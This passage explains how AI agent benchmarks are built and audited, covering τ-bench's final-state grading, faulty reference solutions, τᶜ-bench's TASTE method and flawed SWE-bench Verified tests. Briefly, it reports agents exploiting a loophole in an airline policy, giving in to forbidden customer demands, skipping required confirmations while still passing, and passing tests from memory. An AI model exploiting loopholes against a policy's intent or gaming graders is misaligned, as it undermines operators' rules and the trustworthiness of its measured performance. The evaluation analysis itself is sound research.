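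Lu and colleagues concede that breaking an expert's overall judgment into separate criteria always loses something. To address this, they write the rubrics with the companies and keep revising them. Several companies raised their standards during the project as agents improved, which keeps the rubrics relevant but makes older scores hard to compare with newer ones.

An expert who compares two whole deliverables can notice problems that nobody anticipated, but a single preference combines accuracy and appearance. In GDPval's first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Artificial Analysis scores these qualities separately in AA-Briefcase, a newer test with projects that last several simulated weeks. It uses rubrics to check whether the work meets specific requirements, and separate comparisons to judge the presentation and the depth of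 the analysis.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the GDPval tasks but about 90 points above it on AA-Briefcase. Within AA-Briefcase, Astra did better than Sol on the rubrics and the analysis but worse on presentation. Weaker presentation may also explain part of its drop on GDPval, but GDPval's overall preferences can't confirm this. Astra also took about half as many turns per GDPval task as Sol, so it may simply have done less work on each one.

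## τ-bench: customer service graded by the final database

Much of a customer-service agent's work consists of changing records, which code can compare exactly, whereas experts can disagree about whether a market report is good. Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, built *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) around this kind of comparison. The benchmark gives agents 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. At the end of each trial, the grader compares the database with a stored correct version. Later benchmarks use the same check, although auditors have found faults in about half of the original airline tasks.

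### How a task works

The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can read and change it only through tools, such as one that looks up an order and another that returns items. A policy document sets out what the agent may do. The tools enforce some of the rules, and the agent has to apply the rest. For example, the tools reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but an agent booking a flight has to work out how many bags the passenger must pay for.

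A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer. A hidden instruction gives it the customer's identity, wishes and preferences, and it can't see the agent's tool calls. The trial ends when the simulated customer ends the conversation.

An annotator drafted each task's customer instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory and reworded anything ambiguous. They repeated this until no ambiguity seemed to remain. The team also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the ones it rarely or never passed. The annotator then wrote a reference sequence of state-changing tool calls, which was easier when editing an agent's calls than when starting from scratch. Running the sequence on a fresh copy of the database produces the correct final state.

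### Any order of look-ups passes

In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. Under her instruction, she then prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. The reference therefore has a single state-changing call, which returns the bottle and refunds her credit card.

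One agent might open the order before comparing pet beds and chairs. Another might start with the chairs, open the order twice and use the calculator tool. Look-ups and calculations don't change the database, so both agents pass if they then make the right return. Grading the final database avoids most of the false rejections that requiring the exact reference trajectory would cause.

The grader also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The score is the product of the two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

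task score = (database matches) × (messages contain the required information)

An agent that returned the bottle but told her the exchange would save "about $42" would score 0.

The method assumes that each task has exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues tried to guarantee this by specifying the customer's preferences in the instruction. If Mei Davis's instruction didn't mention saving money, she might choose the return in one trial and the exchange in the next, and the grader would fail one of the trials.

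Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the agent behaved correctly. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step can produce the same final database, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Catching the omission requires a rule about which steps must occur in the trajectory.

### Passing every time

At release, the best model, GPT-4o, passed 61.2% of retail trials and 35.2% of airline trials. Yao and colleagues also wanted to know how reliably an agent handles the same request, so they introduced pass^k, the chance that k trials of a task all succeed. If an agent passes c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

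pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. An agent that passes six of eight trials has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%.

GPT-4o's pass^8 on retail was just under 25%. If it had passed each task 61.2% of the time, the figure would have been 2%, so it must have passed some tasks almost always and others rarely.

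### Two references that broke the policy

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a review, done at Amazon, of every retail and airline task. In one retail task, the reference exchanged an item for itself, using the same ID for the old and new items. The item was on the same order as Mei Davis's water bottle. A real shop might well replace a faulty item with an identical one, but this shop's policy allows an exchange only for a different option of the same product.

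In one airline task, the reference actions were to look up a customer and send a $150 certificate for a delay. The policy allows such a certificate only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wanted neither, so the agent should have left the database unchanged. Because the reference was wrong, the grader failed agents that followed the policy (false rejections) and passed agents that broke it by sending the $150 (false acceptances).

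Running these references evidently didn't reveal the mistakes. The tools enforce only some of the rules, so a sequence can run without an error and still violate the policy. Somebody, preferably not the person who wrote the sequence, has to check each state-changing call against the policy document.

Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" but have two on file, only one of which the grader accepts. In some retail tasks, an agent cancelling an order could reasonably record the reason as "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake", but the reference allowed only one. The Amazon team made some instructions more specific and, for other tasks, replaced the single reference with a list of acceptable ones.

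They estimate that the faults capped scores at roughly 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. If a perfect agent would score 70%, the grader's false rejection rate is about 30%.

Some of the corrections are debatable. In one airline task, the customer says the airline already approved a cancellation by phone. The original reference only looked up the booking, while Amazon's version also cancels it. An airline might not want its agent to cancel a booking based on an unverified claim. Another correction only removed some flight searches and a calculation from the reference, which couldn't have changed any agent's score under a final-state check.

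### How many airline tasks were faulty?

According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a results page on Princeton University's HAL agent leaderboard, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known issues. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this count comes from a review by Amazon. They dropped those tasks and used the remaining 26, which the leaderboard calls the clean version.

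In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, another Princeton-led team (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did its own audit and found a similar number of faulty tasks, 25. Nine had references that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one task, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

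The two audits overlap less than their totals suggest. Both list the same 20 tasks as faulty, but they differ on nine of the 50. If the leaderboard removed exactly the tasks on Amazon's list, five of the 26 it kept are faulty according to Kirgis and colleagues.

Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost no agent passed, especially those on which stronger agents did relatively worse. They gave the failed trials to two language models, asked whether the grader should have passed them, and checked the answers by hand. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that the team judged faulty and wrongly flagged 12 others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 and wrongly flagged nine others. The models were therefore useful for finding tasks that might be faulty, but not for deciding which ones to remove.

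The models had instructions to skip any trial that the grader had passed, so they would probably have missed a task whose only fault was that its grader accepted bad work.

### Scores before and after repair

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the original tasks and on their repaired version, averaging three runs of each:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, repaired | Retail, original | Retail, repaired |
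|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 ranked last on the original airline tasks and first on the repaired ones, so the faults changed the ranking as well as the scores. A model that follows the written policy closely may lose more when the references conflict with it, but the scores alone don't show whether this explains GPT-5's large gain. Some of the gains may also come from easier tasks rather than fairer grading, because the simulated customer had more detailed instructions about what to ask for.

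Removing the faulty tasks also raised scores. GPT-5.2 scored 51.6% on the original 50 tasks and 67.7% on the 26 clean tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page and the corresponding page for the clean tasks. If both figures come from the same trials, GPT-5.2 passed about 34% of trials on the 24 excluded tasks. The highest score of any agent rose from 58.8% to 83.1%, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

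The effect on pass^5 was even larger. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks they considered faulty, the average over 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks. An agent that has to guess what the annotator had in mind can easily score that low. If a customer has two credit cards and the grader accepts only one, an agent that picks at random will pass half of its trials but pass five in a row only 3% of the time.

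Faulty references distort measures other than the pass rate. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. An agent that is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident if the grader rejects it. Most agents' confidence matched their results better on the clean tasks.

Removing tasks is quicker than repairing them, but a smaller set gives a less precise score. With one trial per task, the 95% margin of error on a score of 67.7% is about 18 points for 26 tasks and 13 points for 50. Removal also leaves fewer tests of whether an agent refuses when it should, because most of the references that conflicted with the policy concerned cancellations and certificates.

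### Checking conditions instead of a whole database

τ²-bench added a telecom domain in 2025 with a less rigid way of defining success. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, gave the simulated customer a simulated phone and tools to operate it. If the customer's mobile data isn't working, the agent may have to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode.

The team built the tasks from small problems. Each problem has code that causes it, tool calls that fix it, and conditions that the final state must meet, such as the phone having service. Combining the problems produced 2,285 tasks, from which the team selected 114. A program confirmed that each combined task remained unsolved until the program had applied every fix. This check resembles a fail-to-pass test in coding, and it rules out reference solutions that don't solve the problem.

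Any route that restores the service passes, so the evaluator doesn't have to predict the whole final database. But the grader checks only the conditions somebody thought to include. An agent that fixed the phone but also moved the customer to a more expensive plan would pass unless a condition covered the plan, whereas comparing the whole database would catch the change.

The phone also made the simulated customer more reliable, because the customer's tools and the state of the phone limit what the customer can do. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 16% of telecom conversations and critical errors in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% in retail. A simulated customer that forgets a preference can make a careful agent fail even when the reference is correct.

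However, τ²-bench kept the airline and retail tasks with their faults. When a critic pointed out that OpenAI had emphasized GPT-5's telecom results, an OpenAI employee posting as tedsanders replied that valid alternative solutions can score 0 in the older domains. The employee also conceded that OpenAI highlights evaluations that make it look good.

Sierra repaired the older tasks when it released τ³-bench, which Barres dates to March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement credits Amazon's audit and fixes proposed by outside developers, including several from Anthropic. The project's description, *tau2 bench*, counts more than 75 fixes. The fixes removed incorrect reference actions, clarified instructions, and corrected constraints that no agent could satisfy. The original airline and retail sets total 165 tasks, so the fixes could affect almost half of them, although some fixes were in a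 new banking domain. Sierra's announcement doesn't compare any model's scores before and after the repairs.

The banking tasks still use a final-state check, as do many newer benchmarks in this style. Some evaluators now generate tasks from sequences of tool calls. The tasks still need careful review. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tests agents on customers with realistic emotions. A program runs the references for its 580 tasks to validate them, and people also reviewed every task by hand and found 101 (17%) that needed correction. A person also completed some of the tasks that every model had failed, to confirm that they were possible.

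### The flight-booking loophole

Repairing a reference is harder when people disagree about the right outcome. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench task by using a loophole in the airline's policy, but Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer than the expected one. Anthropic's guide doesn't describe the loophole, but it probably involved basic economy tickets. An agent can't change the flights on such a ticket, but it can upgrade the ticket to economy, and the policy allows flight changes on economy tickets.

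One reading is that the reference was incomplete. Each of Opus 4.5's steps follows the written policy, the customer gets the flight they need, and the airline is paid for the upgrade. The audit by Cuadron and colleagues supports this reading, because their corrected version of a similar task treats upgrading first as correct. If they are right, both refusing the change and upgrading the ticket lead to acceptable final states, and failing Opus 4.5 was a false rejection.

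The other reading is that Opus 4.5 violated the intent of the policy. Airlines sell basic economy tickets cheaply partly because passengers can't change them. If any passenger can get around the ban by upgrading first, it only adds a fee for making changes. The airline may not have wanted this, and an agent that looks for gaps in the rules may find other gaps that cost the airline money. On this reading, the grader was right to fail Opus 4.5, even though the customer was better off.

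The disagreement is about whether the agent should follow the wording of the policy or its purpose, and checking the final database can't settle that. The airline is fictional, so the evaluator can't ask a manager, and the benchmark's designers have to decide. They could add a sentence to the policy that permits or forbids upgrading a ticket in order to change it, or they could leave the policy vague and accept both final states. Keeping the vague policy with a single reference fails Anthropic's own test of a good task, because two experts could easily reach different verdicts. In a set of 50 tasks, one disputed verdict moves the score by two percentage points.

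### Do state-changing mistakes matter more?

Cuadron and colleagues also used the references to study which departures from them go with failure. For each trial, they counted the state-changing calls and the read-only calls, and took the absolute difference between each count and the reference's count. They then fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

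log(odds of success) = β₀ + β₁ × (mismatch in state-changing calls) + β₂ × (mismatch in read-only calls)

For Claude Sonnet 4 on 297 airline trials, β₁ was −3.32 and β₂ was −0.21. Raising e to these powers gives 0.04 and 0.81, so one extra mismatch in the number of state-changing calls cut the odds of success by 96%, and one extra mismatch in read-only calls cut them by 19%. The paper's abstract attributes the 96% to retail tasks, but its results table shows that the figure is for airline tasks. If an agent with no mismatches succeeded 80% of the time, one state-changing mismatch would lower this to about 14%, and one read-only mismatch to about 76%.

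This result comes partly from how the grader works. Suppose the reference makes one state-changing call. An agent that makes none leaves the database unchanged and must fail, and one that makes two will usually end with a different database and fail too. Read-only calls can't change the database, so the grader doesn't count them. A large difference between the two coefficients would therefore appear even if customers cared equally about both kinds of mistake.

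Faulty references probably add to the difference. An agent that correctly refuses to send the $150 certificate has a mismatch of one state-changing call and fails. Some real mistakes also don't show up in the regression. It compares only the number of state-changing calls, so an agent that returns the wrong item has a mismatch of zero.

The 19% reduction is in some ways more informative, since the grader doesn't directly penalize extra look-ups. An agent may make more look-ups when it is confused, or fail because it skipped one it needed. But hard tasks may also cause both more mismatches and more failures, so the regression doesn't show that changing the number of look-ups would change the result. For GPT-5 on airline tasks, the corresponding reduction was 4% and not statistically significant.

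Cuadron and colleagues provide better evidence by adding a safeguard, also called SABER, before state-changing calls. It reminds the agent of the relevant rules and asks the simulated customer to confirm the action. On the repaired airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with reminders, 68.7% with confirmations and 78.7% with both. This suggests that many failures at these steps are preventable. But the researchers didn't try the same safeguards before read-only calls, so we can't tell how much of the benefit depends on choosing state-changing ones. On the repaired retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the safeguard (81.0%) than without it (82.3%).

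In real use, state-changing mistakes can also be expensive or hard to undo. A pass rate doesn't capture this, because an agent scores 0 whether it wrongly refuses a refund or wrongly pays one. Kirgis and colleagues therefore examined 13 airline tasks in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids, and counted how often the agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

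## τᶜ-bench: choosing tasks to cover combinations of tools

τ-bench started from a customer's story and then worked out which tool calls would resolve it. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who write tasks this way reuse a narrow set of tool combinations, because they never look at the range of combinations that exist. The 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench support this claim. Their reference sequences average fewer than three calls, only 30 of the 50 are distinct, and they contain just 20 different pairs of consecutive tools.

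The researchers therefore reverse the order with a method called TASTE, which first picks varied sequences of tools and then has a language model write a story around each one. They used it to build τᶜ-bench, which has 278 tasks in τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom domains and cost $725 to generate.

### Sampling and grouping the sequences

A tool sequence here is an ordered list of tool names without their arguments, so cancelling one booking looks the same as cancelling another. TASTE builds sequences with a simple statistical model that chooses each tool by looking at the previous two. The model learns from the verdicts of Gemini 3 Flash, which reads the domain's policy and judges whether a sequence could arise in a realistic conversation. Leaving out some smoothing and a setting for how strongly the model favors high scores, each candidate for the next tool gets the score

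score = (how often it comes next in plausible sequences) / (how often it comes next in implausible ones)

Suppose an agent has just looked up and cancelled a booking. If changing the booking's flights comes next in 1% of plausible cases and 20% of implausible ones, that step scores 1/20, or 0.05. If sending a certificate comes next in 10% of plausible cases and 5% of implausible ones, it scores 10/5, or 2. The model is therefore 40 times as likely to select sending a certificate as changing the flights.

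After 3,000 rounds of sampling and judging, 86.7% of the model's airline sequences counted as valid, compared with 6.7% when it picked tools at random. Those percentages are consistent with samples of only 30 sequences. The judge in this test also seems to have supplied the training verdicts, so the improvement mainly shows that the model learned what the judge accepts.

TASTE next draws 2,000 different sequences of up to 15 calls and sorts them into as many groups as the benchmark needs tasks. To do this it needs a distance between sequences, which is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other. Replacing a tool with a similar one costs 0.33, and replacing it with a different tool of the same type (both read data, or both change it) costs 0.66. Any other replacement costs 1, as does adding or removing a tool. Here are two short airline sequences:

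| First sequence | Second sequence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Look up booking | Look up booking | 0 |
| Search direct flights | Search one-stop flights | 0.33 |
| Change flights | Cancel booking | 0.66 |
| Send certificate | (nothing) | 1 |
| **Distance** | | **1.99** |

An ordinary edit distance would count each difference as 1, for a total of 3. It would also count swapping one flight search for another the same as swapping a search for a cancellation. The weights are crude, though. Two tools count as similar if they have the same type and their names start with the same word, so "update reservation flights" and "update reservation baggages" are only 0.33 apart, even though rebooking a flight and adding a suitcase are quite different jobs.

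TASTE takes the *medoid* of each group, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. If the judge finds the medoid implausible, the next closest member replaces it.

### Checking solvability with partial hints

A language model then invents a customer and adds the database records that the sequence needs. A program checks that the reference calls run, and another model looks for conflicts with the policy. Finally, an agent attempts the task with hints, which are the reference calls in shuffled order with some of the arguments blanked out. The hints might show that the agent has to send a certificate, but not to whom or for how much. They are partial because an agent with complete hints could copy the answer, while an agent with none might fail a valid task just because it was hard.

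Keren and colleagues tested this check on 136 older tasks. Judging by Amazon's repairs, 17 of them were faulty. The check passed 75% of the valid airline tasks and 83% of the valid retail ones. All of the airline tasks it passed were valid, as were 97% of the retail ones, and the researchers conclude that any task that passes is "almost certainly valid". But few of the older tasks were faulty, and the retail figures imply that the check passed two of the nine faulty retail tasks. If half of all generated tasks were faulty and the retail rates held, only about 79% of those that passed would be valid.

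The hints can also hide a fault in a task, because an agent that has seen the reference calls may choose the credit card the grader expects when an unaided agent would have to guess. The researchers read all 15 tasks that no agent solved and found them valid, but a task that requires guessing between two cards would rarely be among those 15, because some agent would usually guess right.

### Making the customers difficult

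The instructions are deliberately clear up to this point. In one airline task, a customer named Liam Cohen gives his booking numbers, moves a delayed flight, adds two bags to another trip and asks for a $50 certificate. TASTE then has Gemini 3 Pro make the task harder without changing the correct result.

In the harder version, Cohen withholds his booking numbers, and the database contains a second, misleading booking to the New York area. He insists on paying with a card that isn't in his profile, claims a membership level he doesn't have, and demands $150 because "there were three of us delayed". He stops insisting on the card if the agent keeps refusing it. An agent that believes him about the delay will send the wrong amount and fail.

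### Results for Gemini 3 Flash

The researchers' headline result is that Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.82–0.94 on the old tasks to 0.28–0.61 on the new ones. The two ranges aren't quite comparable. The 0.28 is the rate at which it passed an airline task three times in a row, while the old scores are for single trials. The single-trial results are:

| Domain | Model playing the customer | τ²-bench (repaired tasks) | τᶜ-bench |
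|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 34% |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 82% | 56% |
| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 44% |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 55% |
| Telecom | Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 55% |
| Telecom | GPT-5.2 | 94% | 61% |

These are large drops, and the new tasks separate agents that the old ones couldn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored 72% on the old airline tasks with Gemini as the customer, but 64% on the new ones. Other drops may be chance, such as GPT-5.2's from 57% to 49% on the same comparison. The paper gives no error bars, but with 50 tasks in each set, and assuming three trials per task, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points.

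### What made the tasks harder?

The paper's experiments suggest that difficult customers cause agents to fail more than unfamiliar combinations of tools do. When Keren and colleagues compared the clear and harder versions of the same airline and retail tasks, two agents succeeded 36–55% less often on the harder ones. For comparison, Gemini 3 Flash's total drop in success rate from the old benchmark, with the same model playing the customer, was 53% in airline and 50% in retail.

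The researchers also adapted TASTE to AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate apps and there is no simulated customer. Four agents averaged 71% on 24 of the official tasks, 85% on 50 clear tasks built from new sequences, and 55% on harder versions of those 50. New combinations alone didn't lower the scores, but the clear tasks have unusually explicit instructions, which could have offset any extra difficulty.

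*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) provides outside evidence by varying the customer's behavior on existing tasks, including τ-bench's. Customers who kept changing the subject lowered success the most, by 29.1% on average.

Task length also affects success. Keren and colleagues sampled longer sequences, so the airline references went from an average of 2.8 calls to 11.4, with more than twice as many calls that change the database. The agent must get every one of those changes right. If it gets each change right 85% of the time, independently, it will pass 85% of tasks with one change but 61% of tasks with three. Within the benchmarks, success was 13 to 20 points lower on long tasks than on short ones. To isolate the effect of new combinations, an evaluator would have to compare old and new sequences of the same length, with equally cooperative customers.

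### How much did coverage grow?

The paper's main measure of coverage is the share of distinct combinations. This is the number of different runs of two to six consecutive tools in the reference sequences, divided by the total number of such runs. If one task uses tools A, B, C and another uses A, B, D, the pairs are AB, BC, AB and BD, so three of the four are distinct and the share is 75%. Averaged over the run lengths, this share rose from 37% to 78% in airline, the 111% increase that Keren and colleagues report. The corresponding increases were 67% in retail and 87% in telecom.

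Another of their measures, the average distance between two sequences, rose by 124% in the airline domain. Much of that probably comes from length, since two sequences of three calls can't be more than 3 apart. In a fairer comparison that held length fixed, the researchers had GPT-6 Luna write 100 airline sequences directly and drew 100 of the same lengths from TASTE's model. The average distances were similar (3.34 and 3.51), but the share of distinct combinations was 49% for GPT-6 Luna and 84% for TASTE. Nobody checked how many sequences in either set were plausible, and random sequences would also score well on variety.

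Some of the new combinations exist only because the story had to fit the sequence. One retail customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time claiming to have closed it by accident. An agent that skips the repeated look-ups can still pass, because the final-state check ignores them. Even so, agents did use more varied tools. The shortest successful airline trials, one per task, contained 135 different pairs of tools, compared with 41 on the old tasks. (For tasks that nobody solved, the count uses the reference sequence.)

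### Coverage or representativeness?

τᶜ-bench gives every group of sequences one task, however often customers need it, so its task mix differs from real use. Suppose one kind of sequence handles 90% of an airline's requests and nine rare kinds share the other 10%. An agent that succeeds on 95% of the common kind and 50% of each rare kind has a success rate of 90.5% with customers, but scores 54.5% if all ten kinds count equally.

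The low score is useful to a developer because it exposes nine weaknesses that a representative test could easily miss. In a random sample of 50 real requests, each rare kind of request has a 57% chance of not appearing. A developer can also run a coverage test before launch, when there are no real requests to sample. A good success rate doesn't guarantee good coverage. *Skill Coverage* (2026) found that a benchmark left 54–61% of the behavior described in agents' written skills untested. The configuration with the lowest success rate, 33%, covered about as much as one that passed 53% of its tasks.

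An airline deciding whether to let the agent talk to customers needs the 90.5%, which τᶜ-bench can't supply. Keren and colleagues want tasks to reflect common patterns of tool use, but their method doesn't measure which patterns are common. The prompt for the plausibility judge includes the words "uncommon is fine", so a sequence that occurs once in ten requests and one that occurs once in a million can both pass. Choosing the medoid of each group doesn't help, because the medoid is typical only of what the sampling model produced.

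Software testers have argued for decades about whether to search for faults or sample expected use. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls these *debug testing* and *operational testing*, and compares how reliable a program is after the tester fixes the faults each method finds. In one example, a program fails on 1.5% of real inputs. One large fault accounts for 1%, and five small faults account for 0.1% each. The tester has six tests and wants a failure rate of 1% or less. Sampling real inputs achieves this only 6% of the time. A debug tester who aims one test at each fault, and is certain to find the five small ones, always achieves it.

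But if each of those five tests finds its fault only half the time, the debug tester reaches the target 4% of the time, despite finding at least one fault 97% of the time. The program's average failure rate is still slightly lower than after operational testing. So debug testing can be much better when the tester knows where the faults are, but finding many failures is weak evidence that the program has become reliable.

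Developers can also spend a lot of work fixing rare faults. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. This comparison treats all failures as equally harmful.

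### Weighting the groups by real use

An evaluator can serve both aims by testing rare cases more often than they occur and then reweighting the results, as Zhao suggests. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) picks representative questions from a larger test and weights each by its cluster's share of the questions, and *Scales++* (2025) describes the same approach. Weighting τᶜ-bench's tasks by cluster size would estimate success on the 2,000 sampled sequences, which aren't real requests. To estimate success on real requests, an evaluator would have to assign each request in a usage log to the nearest group and compute the weights from those counts.

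A log also leaves some doubt about rare groups. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a range for each share instead of a single number. If m of M logged requests belong to a group, its expected share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s sets how much the evaluator allows for uncertainty before seeing any data. With s = 2 and 100 logged requests, a group that never appears in the log could still account for up to 2% of use. The researchers assumed the shares in their own case study, so they haven't tried this on a real log.

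The bigger problem for τᶜ-bench is that each group has only one task. If one group accounts for 90% of requests, a single task determines 90% of the reweighted score, so the evaluator would need many more tasks from the common groups. Reweighting by tool sequence also doesn't change how difficult the simulated customers are. The estimate will probably be too low unless real customers mislead the agent as often as the simulated ones do.

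## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: a merged fix as the standard of correctness

Inventing tasks, as τ-bench and τᶜ-bench did, also requires writing the correct results. Drawing tasks from open-source software projects avoids this work, because the projects' public records already contain real requests, finished solutions and tests. SWE-bench, its hand-screened subset SWE-bench Verified, and the later, harder SWE-Bench Pro all use these records. AI companies have reported scores on these benchmarks when releasing new models, but audits in 2026 found that many of the tests fail correct solutions and some pass incomplete ones.

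### From a bug report to a task

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report a bug or request a feature by opening an *issue*. A developer can respond with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve of it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It selected merged ones that resolved an issue and came with tests, then filtered them further by running those tests with and without the rest of the change, which left 2,294 tasks.

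The text of the issue becomes the instruction, and the code from before the change is the starting environment. As in Meta's Harvest, the merged change is the reference solution, and fail-to-pass tests check whether the agent resolved the issue. *Regression tests*, which pass before and after the merged change, check whether the agent broke anything else. The agent has to pass all of these tests without seeing them.

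The method takes little work, and maintainers have approved every reference solution. But the developer wrote the tests to confirm that one change worked, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test checks for a warning with the exact wording they had agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see. An agent that makes the setting work fails the test, even though it has fixed the problem the user reported.

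### Two tasks that ask for more than the issue does

The task pylint-4551 comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. One of its programs, pyreverse, draws diagrams of how software is organized. The issue is a request for pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, so that a variable marked as text appears in the diagram as "a : String". The developer who did this put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name even though it isn't mentioned in the issue.

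Suppose an agent's code reads the type hints correctly, but inside an existing function. When the grader loads the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an error before running any tests. The agent gets the same verdict as one that did nothing, even if its diagrams are correct.

The tests for sympy-18199 cover work that is entirely absent from the instruction. SymPy is an algebra library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses x = 0 when a is divisible by p. For example, if a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, then 0 should be among the answers, because a and 0⁵ are both divisible by 17.

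An agent can add the missing answer without changing much else. But the merged pull request resolved three issues, and the instruction describes only this one. According to the developer's notes, the function now also supports composite moduli, meaning values of p that aren't prime. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models often fix the described problem correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

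An evaluator could repair the Pylint task by naming the function in the instruction or by testing the diagram instead. The SymPy task needs either the two missing issues added or some tests removed.

### What 93 developers missed

OpenAI tried to remove tasks like these in 2024. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each. They rated how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. If even one reviewer reported a serious problem, OpenAI discarded the task. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement didn't come only from keeping easier tasks.

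By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced details that the instruction left open, as in the Pylint task. In 26, the tests checked for features the instruction never mentioned, as in the SymPy task. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

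The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tests are flawed. That is a misreading, because OpenAI audited only the tasks that a strong model struggled with. As a share of the whole benchmark, the faulty tasks come to

82 / 500 = 16.4%

The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, so the true share could be higher. Overly strict tests are probably rarer among them, since o3 passed those tasks consistently. But a test that accepts o3's solution may still reject a different correct solution or accept a wrong one.

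Two independent checks also put the share well below half. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 of them invalid. From this they estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models read the instruction and tests of all 500 tasks. Both models judged the tests too strict in 117 cases (23%). On a separate set of tasks with known verdicts, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Correcting for these errors in the same way as for a grader's gives

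(0.234 − 0.04) / (0.89 − 0.04) = 22.8%

so the errors nearly cancel, although the tasks with known verdicts were clear cases and the models may do worse on borderline ones. This count is higher than the others partly because it includes any task whose tests would reject some reasonable solution, even if nearly every agent happens to write the expected one.

So many faults probably got past three reviewers because the reviewers tended to miss the same ones. If half of the original tasks were faulty and the reviewers missed faults independently, each reviewer would have had to miss 58% of the faults to leave 16.4% of the surviving tasks faulty. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two OpenAI researchers, Olivia Watkins says it's much easier to find a fault by comparing the tests with a very capable agent's solution than by considering the task in the abstract.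 Hardly any such solutions existed in 2024.

### Passing by remembering the answer

If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Latent Space reports that the researchers who created SWE-bench put the maximum higher, at 87–95%. Agents do pass some of these tasks, and OpenAI found that they do so partly from memory.

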